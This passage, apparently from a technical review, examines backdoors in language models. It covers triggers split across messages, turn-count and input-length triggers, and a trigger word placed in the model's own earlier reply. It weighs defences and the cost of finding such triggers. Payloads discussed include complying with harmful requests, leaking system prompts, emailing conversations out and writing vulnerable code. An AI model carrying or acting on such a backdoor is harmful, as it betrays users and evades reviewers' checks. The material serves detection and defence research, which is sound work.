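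Repeating the first part of the trigger in both messages tested whether the model needed two different parts. With names, the repeated part almost never produced the refusal, so the model needed both John and Jeff. With rare tokens at the highest poisoning level, one token produced the refusal in about 1% of conversations, but the same token in two messages produced it in 74%. That model had apparently learned to respond to any two rare tokens.

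Adding parts to a trigger makes it harder to teach to the model. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier paper that placed the parts in different sections of a single prompt, also focused on two parts. It warns that with many sections an attacker would struggle to prevent every false activation. This is because a trigger with n parts has 2ⁿ − 2 incomplete combinations that contain at least one part, and the model must ignore them all. Two parts give 2 such combinations, three give 6 and five give 30.

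### Interjections in every message

Chen, Ivanov and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Turn Hidden Backdoor in Large Language Model-powered Chatbot Models*, also spread a trigger over several messages, but they repeated one part at the end of each user message instead of combining different parts. The repeated part was an interjection such as "haha" or "oho", or punctuation such as "??". The payload was an invitation to visit a web link.

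In DialoGPT, a chat model with 347 million parameters, repeated interjections succeeded in 99.5% of conversations on average and repeated punctuation in 99.0%. When only one message contained the trigger, the averages were 97.4% and 83.0%. Repetition helped "!?" most, raising its success rate from 57.5% to 99.8%. Chen, Ivanov and colleagues counted a conversation as a success if any reply in it contained the link, so some of the gain may come from a repeated trigger having more chances to work. None of their four main test models was much larger than DialoGPT, so the figures may not apply to models that write useful code.

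Real users often type "haha" and "??", so a backdoor triggered by repeating such a phrase across messages would sometimes fire by accident. That increases the harm to bystanders but also the chance that somebody reports it. A repeated phrase is also easier to search for than a pair of different phrases, because a tester needs only one conversation per candidate, with the candidate in every message.

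Filters that judge one word at a time, such as ONION, were unreliable against the triggers in both of these studies.

### Half a million pairs

A reviewer with a list of 1,000 candidate phrases can try each of them in 1,000 tests. If the trigger consists of two different phrases in either order, the number of pairs is

1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500

For a trigger made of three phrases, there are about 166 million possible combinations. At one second per test, testing all the single phrases would take 17 minutes, the pairs almost six days and the triples more than five years.

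The count assumes that a tester learns nothing from one part alone. But in all 18 settings that Tong and colleagues tried, at least one part set off the payload by itself in 0.87% or more of conversations. If a part does this at rate h, the rule of three gives about 3/h tries for a 95% chance of seeing the payload. At h = 3%, each of the 1,000 phrases needs about 100 tries. Once the tester knows one part, 999 more tests will find its partner, so the whole search takes about 101,000 tests, a fifth of the original number. For the Llama-3 part that set off the payload alone 60% of the time, four tries per phrase are enough, and the total falls to about 5,000. If h is below roughly 0.6%, testing phrases one at a time saves nothing. The shortcut also requires a payload that is easy to recognise and rare in untriggered answers.

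Other kinds of combined trigger can also fire on a partial match. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) combined the word "cf" with a minimum conversation length, but with straightforward training the model relied mostly on the word, so the backdoor fired in conversations that were too short. *BadLLM-TG* (2026), a study of defences for text classifiers, notes that a sentence-length trigger can work when only part of it is present. A tester may therefore see the payload without guessing the exact trigger.

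Testers can also put many candidates in one conversation. If they divide the 1,000 phrases into 50 groups of 20 and place one group in the first message and another in the second, each conversation tests 400 pairs. Running one conversation for every pair of groups takes 1,225 conversations and covers 490,000 of the 499,500 pairs. The remaining 9,500 are pairs within a group, most of which a different grouping would cover. This takes far fewer conversations than testing each pair separately, but a message containing 20 unrelated phrases is very unlike the conversations in which the model learned its trigger, so the backdoor may activate less reliably. Topics are easier to test than phrases, because the list is shorter and any wording of a topic may work. A list of 100 topics gives only 4,950 pairs.

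A real search would be harder for several reasons. The attacker may have chosen phrases that are not on the reviewer's list, and the vocabulary in Khilar's experiment allows 1.2 billion pairs of single tokens. The order of the parts may matter, as it does for some triggers that coding agents meet, and the results for Mistral show that the distance between them can matter greatly. Testing both orders and three distances would turn the half million pairs into about 3 million tests. A coding payload may also need a suitable request, since a model can't write an unsafe database query when the user wants a sorting function. Testing ten kinds of programming task would bring the total to about 30 million, and someone would have to recognise the flaw when it appeared.

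These numbers apply to a blind search. A reviewer who already has a conversation that ended in the payload has much less to test. They can delete one earlier user message at a time, together with its reply, and run the rest again. A conversation with ten user messages needs nine such tests, each repeated a few times to allow for chance. If deleting either of two messages makes the payload disappear, those two probably contain the parts of the trigger.

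### Decayed contrastive decoding

Tong and colleagues also proposed a defence that needs no knowledge of the trigger. Decayed contrastive decoding changes how the model chooses each token of its answer. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. The last layer yields a probability for every possible next token, but it is possible to calculate such probabilities from an intermediate layer too. The defence looks at the last eight layers, selects the one whose probabilities differ most from the final ones, and scores each candidate token x by

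log p_final(x) − log p_intermediate(x)

The score is high for tokens that gained the most between the two layers. Suppose that an answer could begin with "As", the first word of the stock refusal, or with "Sure". The final layer gives them probabilities of 0.60 and 0.35, so the model would normally refuse. If the intermediate layer gave them 0.30 and 0.05, "As" has doubled while "Sure" has grown sevenfold. The defence picks "Sure", and the model goes on to answer the question. (The numbers are invented.)

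The example works because the intermediate layer already favoured the refusal. If "As" had risen from 0.03 to 0.60 between the two layers, the subtraction would have strengthened "As". Tong and colleagues recognise part of this problem and avoid shallow layers, where the backdoor's output may not yet have formed. Their explanation of where backdoors appear inside a model is a conjecture, supported mainly by the defence's success in their tests.

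Applying the subtraction to every token made ordinary answers worse. The remedy is to make the correction strong for the first token and let it fade exponentially, which is why the name includes "decayed". After a few tokens of a helpful answer, the model tends to continue that way on its own. The published formula does not quite match this description. It puts the fading factor inside the logarithm, where it changes every eligible token's score by the same amount. That change cancels out when the scores are converted to probabilities, so the factor can affect only which tokens are eligible. The description and the formula may therefore give different results, and anyone reusing the method would need to check which version the code follows.

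The defence reduced the success rate to 0.35%, the figure in the paper's abstract, in its two best cases. Both used optimised strings on Mistral, where the rates had been 94% and 79%. The average across all 18 settings was about 12%, and the worst result was 31.5%, for names on Mistral. At 12%, a user who meets the complete trigger six times is more likely than not to see the payload at least once.

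The method adds little computation, since the model computes its intermediate layers anyway and the extra work grows in proportion to the length of the answer. Cleaning the training data with ONION took roughly six times as long as the fine-tuning. The method's main drawback is a loss of quality. Tong and colleagues call the loss on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, slight, but the comparison they cite is between two different models. Llama-3 with the defence scored less than one point out of ten below Mistral. The method also requires access to the model's internal layers, so a customer who reaches a model only through a company's web service cannot use it.

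The fading correction is a more serious limitation for code. The correction is strongest at the first word, where a refusal begins, but an unsafe query may come forty lines into a function that starts out fine. If the correction fades as described, by a factor of about 2.7 with each token, less than 0.01% of it remains after ten tokens. The method would need a different schedule to plausibly stop such a payload, and a correction that stayed strong would bring back the loss of quality that the fading was meant to prevent.

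### Later defences and later triggers

*Lethe*, by Chen, Sun and colleagues, proposes a remedy that has no such schedule, because it changes the model before use. They train a clean model on a small set of trusted data and blend its weights with those of the suspect model. They also add dictionary definitions of the user's keywords to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. Against the topic-based backdoor of Yang, Hao and Lin, this reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 9.5% in GPT2-XL, from 38% to 8% in Llama-2 and from 75% to 16% in DeepSeek-R1. A rival method, CleanGen, did slightly better on DeepSeek-R1, with 11%, but left GPT2-XL at 52%. The results are encouraging but imprecise, since the paper reports both 8% and 17% for what appears to be the same Llama-2 setting.

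*Lethe* also tests its defence on code, but with a different backdoor, in which certain phrases make the model add a harmless print statement. The defence cut the backdoor's success rate from 43% to zero in Llama and from 29% to 4% in Llama-2. However, these models solved only 7% and 13% of the programming problems even on clean requests, and the payload was one fixed line, so the result is weak evidence of how the defence would handle a split trigger and a subtle flaw in a capable coding model.

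Designs have also moved beyond a single conversation. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) describes two in its review of earlier work. One divides the trigger among several reasoning steps, each harmless by itself. The other, from a paper called *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful*, fires only after several separate interactions together meet a condition. Since a model stores nothing between conversations, the hidden record of progress is presumably in text that the model wrote earlier and later receives as input. A tester would have to preserve whatever passes between sessions, such as saved notes or generated files, because starting each test from a clean state would erase the parts of the trigger already collected.

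## Turn number and conversation length as triggers

Unlike a distributed trigger, which works only if the user happens to write its parts, a structural trigger depends only on the form of the conversation, such as the number of turns or the amount of text. Anyone who keeps talking to the model will eventually meet such a condition, without any help from the attacker. Lu and colleagues built a backdoor that responds to the turn number. *MetaBackdoor*, by Rui Wen and colleagues at the Institute of Science Tokyo and Microsoft, describes one that responds to the length of the input. The evidence comes from chat conversations, text classification and single requests, and neither team used vulnerable code as a payload.

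### How the text carries a count

A chat template's markers reveal the turn number because they follow a regular pattern. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual template as a short program that comes with the model's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. The program makes sure that user and assistant turns alternate.

Because user and assistant messages alternate, when the model is about to give its nth reply, the text contains n markers that open a user message and n that open an assistant message, including the marker for the reply itself. At the ninth reply the total is 18, or 19 with a system message. This count does not depend on the content or length of the messages. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which documents a family of open language models, illustrates its format with a Spanish knock-knock joke of four short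 messages. Four messages of a thousand words each would have the same number of markers.

A transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, can turn such a pattern into a number. Its attention mechanism lets each token take a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. Suppose one part of the mechanism gives equal weight to the first token of the text and to every user marker. At turn n, the first token gets 1/(n + 1) of the weight, which is 50% at turn one, 11.1% at turn eight and 10% at turn nine. A later layer could respond once this share drops below 10.5%. The backdoored models may well count in some other way, but the example shows that a transformer can count turns and that late turns are harder to tell apart than early ones.

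A model may not need role tags to recognize turns. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) examined how models with four different architectures represent who is speaking, and found that the style of a passage mattered more than the role tags around it. A model may therefore notice that questions and answers alternate even if the tags are unfamiliar. The study did not involve backdoors, but it offers a plausible reason why renaming the role tags barely weakened Lu and colleagues' turn trigger.

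A model can't count across separate conversations from its input alone, because the earlier ones are no longer in the text. *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a module that counts how many times the trigger has appeared since deployment, and the backdoor fires only after a set number of appearances. In text classifiers, the backdoor stayed dormant until that threshold and then succeeded about 99% of the time. A reviewer should be able to remove the module by loading the weights into a trusted standard implementation of the model. This would not help against a turn trigger, which needs neither an extra module nor tampering with the template file, where *BadTemplate* (2026) puts its condition.

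### The ninth turn

In their main experiment, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned open chat models from four families to produce a payload at the ninth turn and every later one. The payloads were fixed sentences and deliberately degraded answers, not code. On average, the payload appeared on 98.10% of target turns, and 99.96% of other turns were clean. The backdoored models also kept 97.78% of the clean models' performance on general tests.

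The training objective rewards the payload on target turns and normal answers on all others, and it penalizes any payload that appears too early. A further part preserves the model's general ability. In an earlier version of the paper, one model's false-trigger rate rose from zero to 55.5% without the penalty, high enough that a reviewer would have found the backdoor in the first few messages.

With the full objective, short conversations rarely expose the backdoor. If 99.96% of early turns are clean, a stray payload appears in about one of every 2,500 early replies. A tester who held 100 eight-turn conversations would have a 27% chance of seeing one, assuming the replies are independent. If the tester then sent one more message in each conversation, about 98 of the 100 new replies would contain the payload.

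A tester can test a model at the ninth turn without having it generate the first eight replies. Because the model reads its earlier replies as text, the tester can put eight finished turns from an old conversation into the template and request only the ninth reply. Generating 1,000 replies this way gives 1,000 tests at turn nine, whereas ordinary ten-turn conversations would give only 200 replies at turns nine and ten. When many tests share the same eight turns, the software can often reuse the computation for them. This method suits only triggers that don't depend on who wrote the earlier replies, so it could miss a backdoor that responds to the model's own wording.

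The borrowed history also helps testers detect Lu and colleagues' combined condition, which requires both a late turn and the word "cf". A tester with a list of 1,000 candidate words can try each one in a ninth message after the same eight turns, instead of holding 1,000 conversations from the beginning, although the list still has to contain the right word.

### Turns, tokens and imitation

A conversation with more turns usually has more tokens, so a model that seems to respond to the number of turns might instead be responding to length. Lu and colleagues ran an ablation that varied one factor independently of the other and found that the backdoor's activation followed the number of turns.

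They also tested the backdoor on dialogue datasets not used in training, where it succeeded 91.73% of the time. The drop of about six points suggests that the models had learned some features of the training conversations as well as the turn count, but a trigger that works in over 90% of unfamiliar conversations can't depend much on their subject. The result is weaker evidence about coding sessions, where one message may contain a whole source file and the next may be "try again".

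In the earlier version of the paper, the payload appeared on every even-numbered turn. The average success rate was 99.52%, even though a conversation counted as a success only if the payload appeared on all of its even turns. A model could achieve this without counting turns, by reading only its previous reply. It would produce the payload if that reply was normal, and answer normally if that reply was the payload or if there was no previous reply.

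The nine-or-later condition is better evidence that the model counts turns, at least at the ninth turn itself, where all eight earlier replies are normal. From the tenth turn on, the model might only be imitating its ninth reply, which could make the condition look broader than it is. A reviewer who has seen the payload once should therefore replace the bad reply with a normal one before testing the next turn.

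### Filters, retraining and a rewritten template

Input filters barely affected the turn trigger. In the earlier version's tests, ONION lowered the even-turn backdoor's success rate across conversations with Llama-2 only from 99.43% to 99.38%, and back-translation was no more effective.

In the same tests, further fine-tuning reduced the success rate to about 90% in Llama-2 and 91% in Mistral, but did not reduce it in the Qwen and DeepSeek models. Pruning, which removes some of a model's weights, lowered Llama-2's rate to 88%, but also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 46% to 34%. Storing the weights at lower precision, a common way to save memory, left the backdoor intact in all four models.

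Rewriting the chat template, the format in which the models receive the conversation, was far more effective. When Lu and colleagues did this, the attack success rate fell below 5%, but the models also lost nearly half of their MMLU score, which would make the defense impractical for a coding assistant. A model that normally scored 59% would drop to around 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

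A reviewer can still use the rewritten template as a test, because the weakened version won't be used for real work. The reviewer runs the same nine-turn conversation through the model 100 times in the normal template and 100 times in the rewritten one. If a strange sentence appears in 98 of the normal runs and in fewer than 5 of the rewritten ones, something about the format controls whether it appears.

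A weakened model should make more coding mistakes, so general incompetence is an unlikely explanation for a security hole that appears in the normal template and disappears when the model is performing at its worst. The reviewer would have to exclude answers in which the weakened model wrote no usable code, since an empty function has no security hole. Running a clean model of the same family in both templates would also help, because the format could affect the code it writes too. The template would need to change substantially, since the result for renamed role tags shows that a turn trigger can survive small changes.

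### Length as the condition

*MetaBackdoor* uses L(x), the number of tokens in the model's input, including the template's markers. In a conversation the input is the whole history H. Wen and colleagues tested three conditions:

- Threshold: L(x) is at least τ (tau), a length that the attacker chooses.
- Band: L(x) lies between two chosen lengths.
- Exact: L(x) equals τ.

A length threshold suits an attacker who has no further contact with the victim, because a growing conversation will eventually cross it. An exact length is mainly useful to an attacker who can also write the input, because a conversation that grows by several hundred tokens per turn will nearly always skip that length.

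Wen and colleagues first tested news classification, in which the model sorts articles into four categories and the backdoor makes it choose one fixed category. They backdoored Gemma-3, Qwen-3, Phi-4 and Olmo-3, which are open models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters. Qwen-3 and Phi-4 chose the attacker's category in 100% of triggered cases under all three conditions. Gemma-3 did so in 97% of cases with the exact-length trigger and 99.5% with the threshold trigger. A clean model chose that category for 25% of the test inputs, so the backdoor accounts for 72 to 75 percentage points. Gemma-3's accuracy on untriggered articles fell by less than one percentage point.

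The method worked about equally well in Gemma models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, and on two other tasks. On MMLU, however, ordinary accuracy dropped by 5.6 points, which an attentive owner might notice.

Ordinary training data will often contain long texts with correct answers, which contradict the backdoor. When Wen and colleagues added 100 such examples, the backdoor's success rate fell to 78% with the exact condition but was still 95% with the threshold. A developer therefore can't count on a few correct long examples to cancel a length trigger.

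### What the model measures

Attention alone ignores word order, so it would process "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" in the same way. To represent order, models add a positional encoding, a signal that depends on each token's position. Many open models use rotary encoding, which rotates each token's internal vectors by an angle that grows with its position. When the model compares two tokens, the result depends on the difference between their angles, and therefore on how far apart the tokens are.

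Wen and colleagues manipulated this signal in a Gemma-3 model with a threshold of 90 tokens. They gave it articles of 30 to 60 tokens and changed only the position numbers. With normal numbering, the model chose the attacker's category 24.2% of the time. Adding 40 or 80 to every number did not change this rate, but doubling the numbers raised it to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%.

The difference makes sense if the model responds to the distance between tokens. In a 50-token article, the first and last tokens are 49 positions apart. Adding 80 to every position number doesn't change that distance, but doubling the numbers increases it to 98 and tripling them increases it to 147. Both are more than the 89 positions between the first and last tokens of a 90-token text. The words and the number of tokens stay the same in each case.

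A second test used padding, dummy tokens that the model is instructed to ignore. Padding a 50-token article to 100 tokens did not change how often the backdoor activated, while a real 100-token article always activated it. Together, the two tests are good evidence that this model responds to the spread of the text it attends to. They were run only on this model, so they are not evidence about the other three.

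Wen and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from each layer of the model whether an input was long or short. In a clean model, the probe's score fell from a perfect 1.0 to 0.90 towards the last layers, while in the backdoored model it stayed at 1.0 throughout. This difference could help reviewers spot a backdoor, but it is small, comes from one model and one task, and would be hard to interpret without a clean model for comparison. Some legitimate tasks also require a model to keep track of length.

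### A threshold with a soft edge

The experiment closest to programming used CodeAlpaca, a collection of coding requests. The backdoor made the model reveal its system prompt, which may contain a company's private instructions. This worked with system prompts that had not appeared in training, including strings of random characters, so the model was copying whatever prompt it received.

The threshold was 64 tokens, but the change was gradual. The model already revealed the prompt in 15% of cases at 60 tokens, and reached 100% only at 67. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the encoding, which represents neighbouring positions similarly. The transition can be made sharper, but this can make the backdoor less reliable at lengths where it should activate.

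If the length threshold is gradual, a tester can see a first sign of the backdoor without hitting the exact length. Ten inputs of 60 tokens would have about an 80% chance of producing the payload at least once. The tester can then lengthen the input gradually and see whether the payload appears more often.

Fine-tuning this model on news classification reduced the backdoor's success rate to about 40%, while accuracy on the news task was normal. A company that fine-tuned the model for its own purposes would have seen no sign of the backdoor in its usual tests.

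### When a conversation grows into the trigger

In another experiment, a simulated user who never typed a special word held an ordinary conversation with a backdoored model that could call tools. The payload was a request to email the conversation to an outside address.

| Length of the conversation | Trials | Model requested the email | Email contained the real history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
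| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 78.1% | 75.0% |

The rise is clear, but the last figure is imprecise. With 25 successes in 32 trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 61% to 89%. The test for a correct leak compared only the first 30 tokens of the email with the conversation, so it doesn't show that the model copied a long history accurately. The experiment also didn't send any emails. Wen and colleagues call it a proof of concept and point out that a harness may ask the user to confirm before sending one.

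The lengths are also very short for software work. Seven hundred tokens is about 500 English words, and a coding agent's standing instructions and tool descriptions can exceed that before the programmer types anything. A backdoor with this threshold would then fire on the first request, and almost any test would catch it. To avoid detection in an agent, an attacker might need a threshold of tens of thousands of tokens. *MetaBackdoor* reports no test on that scale. If neighbouring lengths are already hard to separate at 64 tokens, the trigger might be unreliable over a very wide range of lengths around a 50,000-token threshold.

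### Defences that change the length by accident

ONION slightly weakened the length trigger, which uses no trigger word, because deleting unusual words shortens the input. At its strictest setting, the filter cut the average test input from 100 tokens to 90, which put some inputs below the threshold and lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 90.5%. BAIT, a scanner that looks for outputs a model is unusually likely to produce, did not flag the length-triggered models.

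STRIP gave a more useful result. This defence makes several copies of an input, mixes unrelated text into each one and checks how much the start of the answer varies. A clean model's answers should vary with the added text, while a triggered backdoor keeps producing the same thing. In these tests, the added text made each input about 60 tokens longer, which unintentionally turned STRIP into a length test. Inputs of 65 to 70 tokens rose well above the threshold of 90, and the backdoored model's answers almost stopped varying. Inputs of 25 to 34 tokens ended up close to the threshold, and the two models' answers varied by similar amounts.

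Wen and colleagues recommend deliberately testing inputs that have similar meanings and controlled lengths. The number of tests needed depends on the trigger condition. Suppose a model accepts up to 128,000 tokens. A single request near that limit would satisfy any threshold condition. If the payload appears there but not in a short request, about 17 further tests will locate the threshold by repeated halving. A band 200 tokens wide could lie anywhere in the range, so finding it would take up to 640 tests at evenly spaced lengths. An exact length could require 128,000 tests, or fewer if nearby lengths can also trigger the payload. These numbers assume that the payload appears every time the condition is met and is easy to recognise, so a real search would have to repeat each test.

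### Telling a turn trigger from a length trigger

*The Model Plants the Trigger* groups the two designs together because both still need a fixed feature of the input, whereas a trigger in the model's own answer does not. The differences between them still matter to a reviewer. The table shows how an ideal trigger of each kind would respond to four conversations, with thresholds of nine turns and 700 tokens.

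| Conversation | Turn trigger | Length trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Two short turns, 100 tokens | No payload | No payload |
| Nine very short turns, 400 tokens | Payload | No payload |
| One message with a long source file, 2,000 tokens | No payload | Payload |
| Nine ordinary turns, 2,000 tokens | Payload | Payload |

A reviewer who tests only the first and last rows can find either backdoor but needs the two middle rows to tell which it is. In another paired test, the reviewer takes a nine-turn conversation that produced the payload and pastes the first eight turns into a single user message as a transcript, followed by the ninth request. The length hardly changes, but there is now one user message instead of nine. If the payload disappears, the turn structure is probably responsible. If it remains, length is the likelier explanation, though a model that recognises speakers by their style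 might still count the turns in the transcript.

The two triggers would also behave differently in a coding agent. Tool calls may add tens of thousands of tokens to the conversation while the number of user messages stays at one. A length trigger could then fire during the first task, whereas a turn trigger might never fire in a session with only three or four requests. However, some chat templates put tool output inside the same markers as user messages. With these templates, the model might treat the eighth tool result after the first request as turn nine. Lu and colleagues did not test this.

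Compaction could switch off either backdoor. It can also mislead a reviewer, because the programmer's complete record of a session may be longer, or contain more turns, than the text the model received. Replaying that record might set off a backdoor that was inactive when the model wrote the answer.

### Vulnerable code as the payload

No published experiment appears to have combined a turn or length trigger with a vulnerable-code payload. The closest evidence on triggers comes from a backdoor that leaks the system prompt in response to coding requests, but its payload is a fixed phrase followed by copied text.

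*FloatDoor* (2026) is the nearest case in terms of payload, and its trigger is also absent from the words of the prompt, depending instead on the computing platform that runs the model. The backdoored model, based on Qwen3-8B, was meant to write exploitable code on one platform and safe code on another for the same single request. The test used programming tasks in which models often make security mistakes, and an automated code analyser judged the answers. Before training on the code payload, the model produced vulnerable code in 11.8% of cases. Afterwards, the rate was about 49% on the target platform and 16% on the other.

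That is a much weaker effect than the 98% Lu and colleagues reported, probably in part because a vulnerability has to fit the task at hand. A turn trigger might therefore produce vulnerable code less reliably than it would produce a set phrase. It could still do serious damage, since a programmer who asked for ten such functions late in a session would get about five vulnerable ones.

Models without backdoors can also make more security mistakes in later turns, which complicates the comparison between early and late turns. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) gives examples of such models meeting a security requirement when they received the whole task at once but missing it when the task was spread over several turns. In one case, the last message repeated that the function must reject insecure algorithms, and the model still left out the check. Repeating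 the rule in every message did not always help, since it led another model to rewrite correct code and introduce errors.

A reviewer therefore has to compare the suspect model's change over a conversation with a clean model's. Suppose that a clean model writes vulnerable code in 12% of first-turn answers and 20% of ninth-turn answers, while the suspect model goes from 12% to 55%. The clean model's 8-point rise is the effect of conversation length alone, which leaves 35 points of the suspect model's 43-point rise to explain. An effect as large as the one in *FloatDoor*, 49% against 16%, would show up in about four out of five comparisons with 30 answers on each side. The ninth-turn requests should match the first-turn ones word for word, and the borrowed history should contain no insecure code that the model could copy.

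## The model's own earlier answer as the trigger

An answer-side trigger is a word or phrase in one of the model's own earlier replies. The user asks a harmless question, the model's answer contains the trigger, and the trigger is then part of the history H that the model reads before every later reply. Yibo Zhang and colleagues tested this design in *The Model Plants the Trigger* (October 2026). They used chat models in two-turn conversations and did not test code. The payload was compliance with a harmful request that the model would normally refuse.

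### A word the user never types

The trigger was "dormant". For example, a user might ask why a certain volcano has been quiet for centuries, and the model might reply that it is dormant. If the next message is a harmful request, the backdoored model complies. With a₁, a₂ and so on for the model's replies, the condition at turn n is

g(H) = 1 if any of a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ contains "dormant", and 0 otherwise

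An input filter works on the user's messages, and neither contains the trigger word. ONION therefore has no trigger word to delete, and paraphrasing the second message leaves the model's first reply unchanged. A filter can interfere only by accident, if it rewords the first question so much that the model answers it differently. Screening the first reply for harmful content would not help either, because a sentence about a volcano is harmless.

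Zhang and colleagues call the user's messages clean, meaning only that they don't contain the trigger. The second message openly asks for something harmful, so a moderation filter could block it even if the filter wasn't designed to detect backdoors. In a coding session, the triggered request could be as ordinary as asking for a database function, which would give a moderation filter no grounds to block it.

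The study used four open models: Llama-2, Mistral, Gemma and DeepSeek-R1. The poisoned training examples came in matched pairs. The two examples in a pair had the same first question, the same harmful request and nearly the same first answer, but only one of the answers contained the word "dormant". The model complied with the request in that example and refused in the other. This pairing makes the model less likely to learn the subject of the question as the trigger instead of the word. The stated poisoning rate counts only the examples where the model complied, which are half of the altered data. At the lowest rate, 5%, the matched refusals made up another 5% of the training set.

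### Two rates and their product

In the tests, each model wrote its own first answer, so the word did not always appear. Across all the settings with "dormant", it appeared in 22% to 65% of attempts. Once it appeared, the models complied with 84% to 100% of the harmful requests. The table gives both rates at the lowest poisoning rate, along with the product of the appearance and compliance rates.

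| Model | Word appeared | Complied once it had appeared | Product | Complied when it had not appeared | Complied after an ordinary first turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 60% | 94% | 56% | 11% | 2% |
| Mistral | 50.5% | 100% | 50.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Gemma | 22% | 100% | 22% | 17% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.5% | 84% | 31% | 0% | 0% |

The headline figure is a conditional rate, because it leaves out every conversation in which the word failed to appear. The end-to-end rate counts all attempts:

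P(word and payload) = P(word) × P(payload, given the word)

For Gemma, this is 0.22 × 1.00 = 0.22. An attacker who tried 100 of these conversations would expect the backdoor to work in about 22, even though the conditional rate is 100%.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless treat the conditional rate as the end-to-end rate. They say they deliberately chose a varied set of first questions, because if every question had produced the word, they could not have checked that the model still refused without it. In a separate test, they picked five questions by hand and asked each one 40 times, and the word appeared every time in every model. This is a reasonable defense if the attacker types the questions and can choose the best ones, but the test covered only the first turn, so the claim assumes that the models would comply as often after those five questions as after the varied set.

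Neither figure applies to an ordinary user. In the three collections of chat conversations the study examined, the word "dormant" occurs in 0.02% to 0.19% of rounds (a user message and its reply). At the higher frequency, a 20-round conversation would have about a 4% chance of containing the word, if rounds were independent. The victim of a coding backdoor would be the programmer, who doesn't want to trigger it, so this background frequency would matter more than the success of five chosen questions.

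The conditional rates are also based on few conversations. The published percentages imply that only about 25 of Gemma's 100 test conversations with a harmful request contained the word. By the rule of three, 25 successes out of 25 are consistent with a true rate as low as 88%.

Gemma also complied with some harmful requests when "dormant" did not appear in its first answer. It did so 1% of the time after an ordinary first turn and 17% of the time after a question meant to bring out the word. Its total compliance rate after such questions was about 35% (22% + 78% × 17%), and over a third of that came without the trigger. The model may have responded to related words such as "inactive", or to the length of the first answer, since the test asked for one-sentence answers to these questions. Either way, a conversation that came close to the trigger could have revealed the payload, as it could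 with some distributed triggers.

Two other trigger words, "innate" and "recessive", gave conditional rates of 73% to 100%. They were sometimes less selective, and in the worst case the model complied with 13% of harmful requests after an ordinary first turn.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of attack success rates are between unlike quantities. The 84% to 100% here is comparable with the 98% that Lu and colleagues reported for the ninth turn, because the condition already held in both cases. The products in the table measure a different quantity.

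### A weaker refusal signal

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the trigger's effect on Llama-2's activations. Earlier research had found that a model's tendency to refuse corresponds roughly to one direction in the space of its activations. To estimate that direction, they ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through the model and subtracted one average from the other:

r = average activation on harmful instructions − average activation on harmless ones

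The refusal signal for a conversation is how far its activation extends along r. The comparison used 100 pairs of conversations with the same harmful request. The first replies differed by a single word, the trigger "dormant" in one and an unrelated word such as "serene" in the other. The signal averaged 67.89 with the trigger and 71.04 without it, and it was lower with the trigger in 95 of the 100 pairs.

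The direction of the effect is consistent, but the signal falls by only about 4%. The study reports no such comparison for the original Llama-2, so some of the difference could come from the ordinary meanings of the two words. It also does not show that the weaker signal causes the compliance. Raising the signal again and checking whether the refusals returned would test that, but Harabor and colleagues failed to switch off backdoors selectively with a similar method, so the refusals might not return.

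The paired design is the useful part for a detector, because requests differ in how strongly they provoke a refusal. A signal of 68 therefore means little by itself, but a drop after changing one word in an earlier reply is much easier to interpret. The measurement also takes little compute, since the model only has to read the conversation, not write a harmful answer. However, it requires access to the weights, and a tester has to guess which word to change. A coding backdoor would also need a different signal, because a model that writes a vulnerable function would not have refused the request anyway.

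### Defences that leave the reply alone

The study tested ONION, back-translation through German, lower-precision weights and RAP, which adds a rare word to the input and measures how much the model's prediction changes. With these defences in place, the conditional success rate stayed between 83% and 100% in Mistral and Gemma, and between 71% and 99% in Llama-2 and DeepSeek-R1. Zhang and colleagues describe the changes as marginal, which understates the largest ones. In one DeepSeek-R1 setting, back-translation and lower precision each cut the rate from 96% to 74%, though the backdoor still worked in most cases.

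Both rates are needed because the end-to-end rate can fall while the conditional rate stays the same. In a Mistral model stored at lower precision, the headline conditional rate remained 100%, but the word appeared in 10% of attempts instead of 41%, so the end-to-end rate fell by three quarters. The other two Mistral models showed no such drop, so the 10% may be a chance result or an error.

As described, none of the four defences edits the model's earlier reply, which contains the trigger. The obvious alternative is to remove or shorten old replies before the model processes them again. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects answer quality in real conversations, without any backdoor. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary cut the text to roughly an eighth, and the next answer was often as good as with the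 full history. Replacing the replies with a bare placeholder lowered quality modestly.

This could defend against answer-side triggers, but nobody has shown that it does. In Huang and colleagues' set-up, the same model wrote the summaries, and a one-sentence summary of an answer about a dormant volcano may well contain the word "dormant". Using a different model to write them, or using the placeholder, would be safer. In coding, the next request often depends on the exact text of the previous answer, so the harness would at least have to keep the code.

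Zhang and colleagues report three limitations. The attack needs a conversation with more than one turn. It fails if a strict system prompt or decoding method keeps the model from using the trigger word. In most of their experiments, the harmful request came directly after the reply containing the trigger, so they do not know whether the effect would last through several unrelated turns.

### Code, comments and plans

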